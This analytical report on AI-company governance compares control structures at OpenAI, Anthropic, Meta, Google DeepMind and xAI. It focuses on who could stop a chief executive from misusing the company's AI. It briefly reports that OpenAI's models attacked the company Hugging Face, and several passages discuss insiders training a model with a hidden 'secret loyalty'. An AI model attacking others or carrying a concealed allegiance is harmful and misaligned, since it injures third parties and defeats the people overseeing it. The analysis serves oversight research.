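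On the other reading, the form worked because it gave regulators a legal basis to intervene. When OpenAI tried to end nonprofit control in 2024, two attorneys general could threaten to go to court, and the company gave up the plan. Even the OpenAI Foundation now credits their reviews with strengthening its governance. By contrast, no official was in a position to demand anything in return when xAI dropped its PBC status the same year.

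However, most of what the attorneys general secured was already in place. The nonprofit had control, the safety committee existed and the OpenAI Charter was public. The attorneys general added outside supervision, such as the notice periods and the annual report, and a requirement that a few directors serve only the nonprofit. The outcome is much better for the public than the December 2024 plan, but worse than the 2019 structure. Not For Private Gain calls it a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

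The attorneys general also had leverage mainly because OpenAI needed to complete a transaction by a deadline and they could delay it. A regulator doesn't have this leverage over a company that lets its oversight weaken without proposing a transaction.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company, after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two statutes at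 its head, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. California could use both against a company that had never been a charity, so its ability to bring this suit did not depend on OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit.

The evidence therefore supports the second reading on control of the company and the first on its money. Control matters more than money for insider misuse. A profit cap reduces what investors can gain from haste, but it would not stop a chief executive from ordering that a model be trained with a secret loyalty. The power to replace the board might, if the people who hold it were willing to use it against colleagues. The founding form preserved that power, and the attorneys general settled for having two of the nonprofit's eleven directors hold no seat on the company's board. The attorneys general could ask for more if the listing requires a change to the Class N shares,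 because OpenAI would again need to complete a transaction that they could delay.

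## The trust and the founders' share at Anthropic

No charity controls Anthropic, so its founders and investors changed its structure without needing an attorney general's approval. The company incorporated as a public benefit corporation in 2021, gave a trust the power to elect directors in 2023, and gave its founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote when it listed in November 2026. The trust and the founders now share control of the board, and neither can fill a majority of its seats alone.

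### A promise in 2021 and a trust in 2023

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation (PBC) from the start but soon reworded its purpose. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that the purpose in the 2021 certificate of incorporation was advanced AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

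The plan for the trust also dates from 2021. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the documents for its Series A, an early funding round, had provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. The company spent the interval looking for weaknesses in the design and for suitable people. The trust received its Class T stock when the Series C closed in May 2023. In return, Series C and later investors gained the right to elect a director to a new board seat.

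Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and, according to Morley and colleagues, must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. The people the trust oversees can therefore influence its membership but cannot veto appointments.

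Trustees may ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information. It must give the trust advance notice of certain major actions, such as a sale of stock that carries at least half of the votes. The charter in force in 2024 required only five days' notice of such a sale.

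The trust gained the right to elect directors in steps, first one of five, then two, then three. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and because it thought a young company often works best with few stakeholders involved in its decisions. The last step was to come in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, eighteen months after its creation.

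### How shareholders could overrule the trust

The trustees and the stockholders could change the trust's terms together. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trust could elect a majority of the board. This limit was presumably meant to prevent the trustees from expanding their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and did not say how large the majority had to be.

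In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies for the site AI Lab Watch, criticised Anthropic for not publishing the shareholder thresholds for ending the trust. He warned that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to end it whenever it did something they disliked, and that this threat could keep the trustees from acting even if the investors never carried it out. He also argued that publishing the thresholds would do Anthropic very little harm unless they were weak, so its refusal suggested that they were weak.

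He then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could change the trust's powers either in a single vote or with the separate consent of three groups.

| Consent required | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote: all voting shares except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Or separate votes: founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
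| with Series A stock | A majority | 50% |
| and other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

The higher thresholds made the separate votes much harder to win. The seven founders own almost equal stakes, so getting 75% of the founders' stock required the votes of six founders, up from four before.

Stock without voting rights did not count towards any threshold, so a large non-voting stake would not have helped Amazon or Google reach one. A charter amendment that changed the trust's powers also needed the approval of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, weakening it would have required votes from at least two of them.

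This answered much of the criticism, at least for attempts to amend the charter. The trust agreement, which governs the trustees, was still unpublished. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement and the charter use the same procedures for important amendments. The shareholder thresholds were therefore probably the same, though the requirement for 75% of the board may not have applied.

Stein-Perlman had also worried that the company and some of its stockholders could "enforce" the trust. He later reported that someone independent of Anthropic had told him this was normal in Delaware and relevant only if the trustees broke the trust's rules, though he had not verified this. By then he tentatively thought the thresholds were very reasonable.

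The trust's purpose covers both the public's interests and investors' financial interests, and only the company and its stockholders can enforce it. Trustees who slowed the company down would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit than trustees who never objected to anything.

Another reader thought that few boards or similar bodies are very effective, whatever their formal design. The trust's record before the listing somewhat supports this view.

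### Seats that stayed empty

The trust should have elected its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, until May 2024. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The remaining trustees did not promptly replace either of them.

The longest delay came after November 2024, when the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic did not say that trust-appointed directors made up a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston reconstructed these dates in a comment on Stein-Perlman's original post. Kreps left the board on 22 May, and by Kingston's count it then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders.

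It was not clear who the trust's directors were. Kingston first counted Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in February 2026, as one of them, but later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president. If so, the trust's majority in April depended on a senior executive.

The trust had only three members by then: Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they represented foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI. This gap may matter less for insider misuse, since people who know government well may be good at recognising an illegitimate order. But to find out whether someone has planted a secret loyalty in a model, the trustees would need advice on which tests to ask for.

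Shareholders had no part in electing the trust's directors, so the failsafe doesn't directly explain these delays. The trustees may have struggled to find suitable people or seen no urgency while the company was doing well. Either way, they went seventeen months without using a power that the company's founders had spent two years designing.

### The five share classes at the listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cited a report by The Information that the founders would receive extra votes. Dario Amodei then owned about 2% of the company. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The company and its founders sold 980 million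 shares in the offering, about 7% of the shares outstanding afterwards, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*.

UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic said its new structure has no direct precedent among public companies. NDTV Profit compares the structure's five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
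| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

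Class N stock lets Anthropic raise money from large technology companies without giving them influence over its board. Amazon's Class N shares make up 14.6% of the company. Seven companies, including Google and the chip maker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of ordinary votes will grow as these companies sell. If the founders held normal supervoting shares, this growth would gradually weaken their control.

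### Why the founders' share always carries 50.1%

The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the charter sets its weight afresh for each vote, on the date that determines who may take part. Let *V* be the number of votes that all other shareholders could cast on a general matter, and *x* the number of Class F votes. The charter sets *x* so that

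*x* / (*x* + *V*) = 0.501, which gives *x* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004 × *V*.

If other shareholders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If the company issues 2 billion new Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion, which is still 50.1% of the total. Ordinary supervoting shares can be diluted. A founder who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes for each, controls about 53% of the vote. If the company issues 20 more one-vote shares to other people, the founder's portion of the vote falls to about 48%.

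The formula counts the votes that shareholders could cast, so the founders' portion of the votes cast rises when other shareholders don't vote. If the others cast only 60% of their votes, the Class F share provides about 63% of the votes cast.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, or roughly 13% of the shares outstanding after the listing. The founders' combined voting power is therefore greater than 50.1%, though the Class A part can be diluted or sold.

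No founder controls the Class F share alone. Each of Founder LLC's seven members has one vote, regardless of their stake in Anthropic. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. Any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of the shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

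If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A shareholders take part. With seven founders voting on a yes-or-no question, this can only happen if at least one abstains. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

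If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Founder LLC could lose four members and still keep the share. If it continued to decide by simple majority, two people could then direct the founders' 50.1%.

Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement, but the reported conditions do not include a fixed date. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the board will also become staggered, with three-year terms, so public investors who gain the founders' votes will not be able to use them on every seat at once.

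### Who can replace the chief executive

Only Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, so control over that decision depends on who fills the board's seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors directly and that the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove this person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei is one of its members. The usual description of the trust as electing four directors omits this consent requirement.

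The seventh director has the deciding vote when the trust's three directors and the founders' three disagree. This director is also unusually hard to remove, because neither the trust nor the founders can do it alone. If the seat is empty and the board splits three to three over removing the chief executive, the chief executive stays.

The structure should work well if one founder misuses the company's AI and the others object. Suppose the chief executive is the one misusing it and four of his co-founders turn against him. They can direct the Class F share and replace the three shareholder-elected directors when those seats come up for a vote. If the trust's three directors sided with them, there would be six votes to dismiss him, and only four are needed.

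It works much less well if the chief executive keeps the support of three other founders. The four would control three board seats, and the trust would need the seventh director's support. Choosing that director may therefore be the trust's most important decision, and the choice requires the consent of people close to the chief executive.

Anthropic has long presented its chief executive's job security as a strength. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. A spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive even after it had appointed three of the five directors. The trust itself did lack that power, but the directors it elected could have dismissed him. The law professor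 Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, said she could see a similar crisis happening at the company. The job security that Israel described to reassure investors would also make it harder to remove a chief executive who should go.

### Who can remove a trust-elected director or end the trust

The trust can remove the three directors it elects directly, and no other shareholder can remove them without cause. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders as a whole can still remove a director for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, the founders would have a majority in that vote. But the trust could then elect a replacement, so the founders would gain little unless they wanted to remove a particular person.

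In June 2026, Fortune (2026) called an investor supermajority's power to end the trust a "kill switch". The 2024 rules for ending the trust could not stay the same after the listing, because they relied partly on preferred stock, which normally becomes common stock when a company lists.

The Class F share would also have changed the vote to end the trust. If the charter kept the 85% threshold and counted the Class F votes, the other shareholders could reach at most 49.9% on their own, so they could never end the trust without the founders. The founders could end it with the support of about 70% of the other votes. Investors had demanded the power to end the trust as protection against the trustees, but they could then use it only if most of the founders agreed.

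In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the public filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' part in this seems to depend on their Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain special matters. Employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity, and the shares expire when the Class F share does. Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on how many votes Class E carries in a decision about the trust, which press accounts of the prospectus leave unclear.

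If he is right, Anthropic has moved the power to override the trust from investors to people who work for the company. The link to charity makes some sense, because an employee who has given away most of their stock has less to gain personally from ending a trust that slows the company down. But these employees also depend on the company for their jobs, and the chief executive influences their careers. They might protect the trust well against greed but less well against leaders they admire or fear.

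The founders could also try to end the trust through a merger or a move to another state. The Class F share gives them the shareholder majority needed for either, but they would also need four of the seven directors to propose it. The seventh director would again have the deciding vote, unless the charter gives the trust a separate vote on such transactions.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that someone not bound by Anthropic's mission ends up holding the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions would leave them a lot of freedom, as at any PBC, and the new holder could choose the directors.

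### Seven founders instead of one

The best argument for the Class F share is that it concentrates power less than SpaceX's structure does. Musk can outvote everyone else at SpaceX by himself, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Anthropic's plan spreads power beyond its chief executive. Amodei has to persuade at least three other people before he can direct the founders' votes, and even then the trust elects three directors whom he did not choose.

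The share also protects the trust from outsiders. Without it, investors who disliked the trust could have gathered a majority of the ordinary votes, elected three hostile directors and tried to persuade the fourth. Investors in OpenAI and the parent company of Ben & Jerry's got rid of restraints that cost them money. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they are less likely to attack the trust for the sake of the share price.

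But the seven founders have close ties. They have worked together for years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister. Together, the siblings need only two of the other five founders to direct the Class F vote. Membership of Founder LLC also seems to depend on staying at the company, since Financial Express describes the vote as belonging to each "continuing" founder. If so, a chief executive who can push a co-founder out can also take away that person's vote.

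The structure gives the founders a far larger share of the votes than of the equity. Under the condition that Bebchuk and Roe describe, the founders, who together hold 13% of the shares, would lose from a reform unless it raised the company's value by almost eight times the private benefits they gave up. Four founders are enough to block a reform. They hold about 7% of the shares between them, so they would need a gain of nearly fourteen times their own private benefits. These figures leave out the founders' pledge to charity, which further reduces their personal gain from a higher share price.

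The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true, but the same belief could lead them to dismiss outside objections, and people who misuse powerful AI may sincerely think they are the right people to control it. If most of the founders make that mistake, the trust is a weak check on it, because it can act only with the support of a director acceptable to them. The law professor Stavros Gadinis likewise told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety only up to a point.

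The Class F share makes the company safer from impatient investors and probably from a single founder, since six colleagues can stop him. It makes the company less safe from a majority of the founders acting together, because outside shareholders can no longer replace the directors those founders choose. The share is an improvement if the concern is that commercial pressure will make Anthropic less cautious. For the gravest kinds of insider misuse, it seems worse than the earlier structure, in which the trust, the founders and the investors each had some votes that mattered.

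Investors did not appear to mind the founders' control. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had announced, and the first trade was 34% above that price. Investors may have approved of the arrangement or wanted the shares enough to accept it.

### When Anthropic's structure was set

Anthropic settled little of its governance at its founding. It adopted a purpose clause, which it soon rewrote, and its first investment documents created a committee that would have no power for two years. The trust received its powers in 2023, gained the right to a board majority in 2024 and used that right in 2026. The founders received their voting majority only when the company was worth around a trillion dollars.

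The early promise probably still made it easier to create the trust in 2023. Series A investors bought their shares knowing that an independent body would one day elect directors, and later investors negotiated with a company that had already committed itself to one. It is difficult to say how much the promise helped, since shareholders agreed to something more drastic in 2026. The founders probably could not have passed the necessary charter amendment without other shareholders' support, because they owned too little of the company. Those other shareholders gave up their voting majority to seven people, and the trust's directors were in a position to object.

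The people running the company supported both changes. Anthropic's history therefore shows that founders with enough bargaining power can restrain themselves or strengthen their own position long after founding, but not that anyone else could have made either change against their wishes.

The listing may be more of a critical juncture than the founding was. Before the listing, founders, employees and investors all had votes that could affect a charter change. Now almost any such change needs the vote of the Class F share. Investors who want to put a time limit on that share must win over four of the seven founders, hope for a deadlock among them, or wait until five have left.

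## Control by a founder or parent company at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

At Anthropic, four founders must agree before they can direct the votes of the Class F share. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, don't need anyone else's agreement. Google DeepMind's leaders run one unit of a company that other people control, and they spent years trying to negotiate more independence.

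### How few shares a founder needs

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder controls the company by owning more than 1 / (*k* + 1) of it. At ten votes a share, that threshold is about 9.1%, and Zuckerberg owns well over that much of Meta.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. In April 2026, Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares. His Class B shares made up 13.5% of all Meta's shares but gave him 60.8% of the votes.

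Mark Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his Meta stake and still outvote all other shareholders combined, if his shares lose their extra votes when he sells them, as founders' shares usually do. To reduce his share of the votes to 50% by issuing new Class A shares, Meta would have to increase its total number of shares by nearly half.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, introduced the ten-vote shares in 2009, five years after its founding and three years before it went public. In 2016, it proposed a class of non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his stake without losing control. His own votes carried the proposal, but other shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before the trial. The lawsuit did not reduce the control he already had.

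### Meta's outside shareholders

In May 2026, the pension plan of the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management asked Meta's board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the total vote. *Meta AGM Results*, a blog post, estimates the vote among outside shareholders by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the votes against the proposal.

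| Votes counted | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | 1.31 billion | 3.65 billion | 26.5% |
| Without Zuckerberg (estimate) | 1.31 billion | 0.23 billion | 85.2% |

The estimate assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against the proposal. He must have cast most of them that way, because the other shareholders together have only 2.2 billion votes and 1.3 billion votes went in favour. Even if every outside shareholder who didn't vote counts as an opponent, about 60% of the outside votes supported the change.

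Another proposal, from the treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund, asked Meta to publish voting results separately for each share class, which would show how often Zuckerberg outvotes the other shareholders. It won 20.1% of the total vote and, by the same method, 64.7% of the outside vote, so Zuckerberg's votes seem to have defeated it.

This is strong evidence of lock-in. Even if the proposal had passed, it would not have removed the extra votes, because it was only a request. Removing them takes a charter amendment, which the board would have to propose. Zuckerberg elects the board and holds a majority of both the total votes and the Class B votes.

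Meta says that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under stock exchange rules, and that the independent directors meet without management. Those rules mainly concern a director's business and family ties to the company. Zuckerberg, as the controlling shareholder, can still replace directors who meet them.

### Alphabet's three classes

Alphabet, Google's parent, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Google listed in 2004 with Class A and Class B shares and distributed Class C shares in 2014. Class C lets the company pay staff and buy other companies with shares that do not dilute the founders' votes.

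Non-voting shares also lower the threshold for control. If they make up a fraction *n* of all shares, a founder needs to own only (1 − *n*) / (*k* + 1) of the total. At Alphabet, *n* is roughly 45%, so holders of ten-vote shares can control the company with about 5% of its shares instead of 9.1%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes with about 6% of the shares.

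Sundar Pichai, rather than Larry Page or Sergey Brin, is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. If he misused the company's AI, Page and Brin could replace the board, which could then replace him. Nobody at Meta or SpaceX can remove the chief executive this way. However, Page and Brin each have only about a quarter of the votes, so they would have to act together or win over many other shareholders. The arrangement also offers no protection against misuse by Page and Brin themselves, and Brin has gone back to working on Google's AI models.

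### How DeepMind sought independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. As a condition of the sale, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. They also reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use the technology for military purposes. Neither company ever published the names of the board's members.

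DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), they feared leaving powerful AI under a single company's control. The options included partly spinning DeepMind out of Google and adopting a legal form that nonprofits use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

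Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep up with competitors. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, which gave him more resources and influence inside Google but not the independence he had sought.

After the sale, DeepMind's founders were in a weak position because Google owned all of DeepMind's shares. Under British company law, a sole shareholder can remove a company's directors and rewrite its constitution. The founders could still threaten to leave and take researchers with them, which is probably why Google negotiated for so long, but they could not force Google to agree to anything.

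DeepMind's founders may have had more than a promise. In 2019, the magazine 1843 cited an unnamed source who said that a contract gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's artificial general intelligence if the company ever built it. If this is right, the founders obtained a decision right, but it would take effect only when someone decided that a system counted as general intelligence, and it offered no protection against ordinary reorganisations before then. There is no public sign that the ethics board ever tried to use the contract, or that it still existed when the talks ended.

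DeepMind's weaker safeguards did not last. In 2016, its health division appointed a panel of outside reviewers who could publish criticism but not veto anything. Google disbanded the panel after deciding in 2018 to absorb the division. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In both cases, Google needed no one else's consent to end a safeguard meant to restrain it.

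When they sold the company to Google, DeepMind's founders could have asked for a special share, held by an outside trustee, with a veto over changes to the ethics board. They had some bargaining power because Facebook had also been interested in buying the company. But the share would have had a limited effect, because a veto over a subsidiary's constitution does not stop the parent from moving researchers and computers elsewhere in the group. To be secure, the founders would also have needed rights over the technology and the staff, and Google might have refused to buy the company on those terms.

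### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. OpenAI's other founders had refused to let him control their laboratory in 2017, but at xAI he had no equal partners who could block him.

By May 2024, when Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still pending, xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The public learned of the change only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. xAI's benefit status had lasted about fourteen months and protected nobody, because Musk, whose conduct it might have constrained, could arrange to end it.

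xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. After the second deal, anyone who wanted a say in how xAI was run needed votes in a rocket and satellite company.

SpaceX says its registration took effect on 11 June 2026. Its shares began trading that month. In *Everything You Need to Know About the SpaceX IPO*, Urwin (2026) calls the listing the largest in stock market history. The company raised $75 billion and was at one point worth more than $2 trillion.

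### Musk's votes and the terms for removing him

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a preliminary prospectus filed on 3 June, puts Musk's voting power after the listing at about 82.3% if the banks running the sale buy all the extra shares on offer, which SpaceX later announced they had done. A table in the prospectus gives 84.4% because it includes 350 million shares he has an option to buy. About a fifth of all votes at SpaceX come from restricted shares that Musk can already vote but will keep only if he meets conditions that include performance targets. Counting those shares, he has roughly 46% of the equity.

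The most important rights belong to the Class B shares as a separate class, so the 82.3% matters less than it seems to. Class B holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up, so they would choose five directors on a board of eight. Only they can remove Musk, a restriction that Lucian Bebchuk called "not common" in comments the Miami Herald reported.

Musk could sell about nine-tenths of his 5.2 billion Class B shares and still hold most of the class. Other people hold fewer than 500 million Class B shares, and a Class B share normally becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it. His remaining Class B shares would amount to less than 4% of SpaceX, well below the 9.1% threshold, but his majority of the class would still let him choose most of the board and prevent anyone else from dismissing him. If the other holders sold their Class B shares, he would need even fewer to keep that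 majority.

The conversion terms in the prospectus set no end date for the extra votes. Class B shares keep those votes if Musk transfers them to family members or certain trusts, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain related entities. Class B holders must also approve any change to their class's rights. Class A holders have no equivalent protection because the charter removes most of the class votes that Texas law would otherwise give them.

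### What Texas law adds

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. The shareholder who brought that case owned nine Tesla shares. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, but the case had already shown that a shareholder with a tiny stake could make a controlling executive defend himself in court.

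A SpaceX shareholder must hold 3% of the shares, alone or with others, to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX valued such a stake at about $53 billion at the offering price. The shareholder must then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of the law. The bylaws also prohibit class actions and jury trials and send most disputes to a specialised Texas court.

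SpaceX applies the same 3% requirement to shareholder proposals. Federal rules normally let anyone who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years submit one, and small investors at Meta keep using these rules to submit proposals about Zuckerberg's votes. At SpaceX, the proposer must also have held the 3% for six months and must solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since all shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, any other proposer must ask for Musk's support to meet this condition.

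Courts may strike down parts of this arrangement. SpaceX expects an eventual challenge to the Texas law on shareholder proposals, and it warns that courts have not tested its claim that a state court can hear certain federal securities cases. However, a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold for lawsuits at another Texas company.

Delaware law would also allow the ten-vote shares that give Musk voting control, but Texas law makes it easier for a company to block the type of lawsuit that stopped Zuckerberg's plan for non-voting shares. A SpaceX shareholder could still bring some claims individually, at their own expense, and regulators and prosecutors can bring cases without owning shares.

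### Newer laboratories

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The Information reported that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Members of the founding team also reportedly hold shares with 100 times the normal votes and have let Murati cast those votes. At that ratio, slightly less than 1% of the shares is enough for a majority of the votes. If the reports are right, neither the board nor the investors can dismiss her. Thinking Machines is also a PBC, but the other directors would still be unable to outvote her if they thought she had neglected the public benefit.

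Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He owned about 84% of DeepSeek, according to company records that journalists examined in early 2025, so he has not needed special voting rights to control it. DeepSeek had no outside investors who could ask for board seats.

Founders whom investors compete to back still seem able to get strong control of their companies, though two companies are a small sample. Investors accepted such terms when they put about $2 billion into Thinking Machines' first funding round. Outside shareholders may regret these terms later, as most of Meta's now seem to.

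### The case for founder control

Meta's board defends the ten-vote shares mainly by arguing that they let the company plan for the long term. A founder who cannot be outvoted can give up revenue for years without worrying about shareholders forcing a change of course. Axios reported that SpaceX and the companies it absorbed lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and many boards would find it hard to defend such a loss while also planning data centres in orbit. The same freedom would let a founder delay a dangerous model while competitors released theirs.

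Founder control also prevents hostile takeovers. Nobody can acquire Meta without Zuckerberg's consent, however much they offer the other shareholders. This protection could matter a lot if a buyer cared less about safety or was acting for a government that wanted the technology. Musk's offer for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit shows that hostile bids can happen.

A controlling founder can also act quickly against most insiders. If an engineer or senior executive planted a secret loyalty in a model, Zuckerberg or Musk could dismiss that person the same day without persuading a divided board.

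These advantages depend on what the founder wants. NorthStar's proposal cites a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, after investors became alarmed by its spending on AI. The following spring, Meta's directors were still overseeing an expansion of its computing infrastructure. In this case, the founder's control allowed Meta to develop AI faster than these investors would have preferred. The same control could equally protect a more cautious approach, but nothing in the share structure makes that more likely.

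### The case against it

Two days before the registration took effect, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to SpaceX, objecting that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew. The investment fund overseers whose letter Fortune reported similarly complained that shareholders would carry most of the economic risk without having a say.

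Musk's large stake gives other shareholders some protection. Under Bebchuk and Roe's condition, Musk, with 46%, would gain financially from a reform if it raised the company's value by more than about 2.2 times the private benefits he gave up. For Zuckerberg, with 13.5%, the figure is about 7.4 times. By this measure, Musk has more reason than Zuckerberg to accept a reform that benefits shareholders, even though Musk's control is harder to challenge.

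The more serious objection, for insider misuse, is that no body inside the company can remove the controller. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then elect a new board that would reinstate him. The dismissal might still delay him and show the public that something was wrong. SpaceX's directors cannot even dismiss Musk. They could resign or alert the authorities, and staff could refuse to carry out an order. The federal government could threaten to take its business elsewhere, since its agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, but it also relies on the company's rockets and satellites.

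A founder can give up some of this power at any time. Musk can convert his Class B shares into ordinary ones. Zuckerberg could keep his votes but have Meta, a Delaware company, grant an independent shareholder a veto by contract. But a founder who is willing to accept such a limit probably needs it less than one who refuses.

The founder's character is also a poor guide to how the votes will be used decades from now. Musk can pass his Class B shares to family members, so an investor who trusts him with xAI's models is accepting successors whom no other shareholder chose.

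## Formal board authority and actual CEO power

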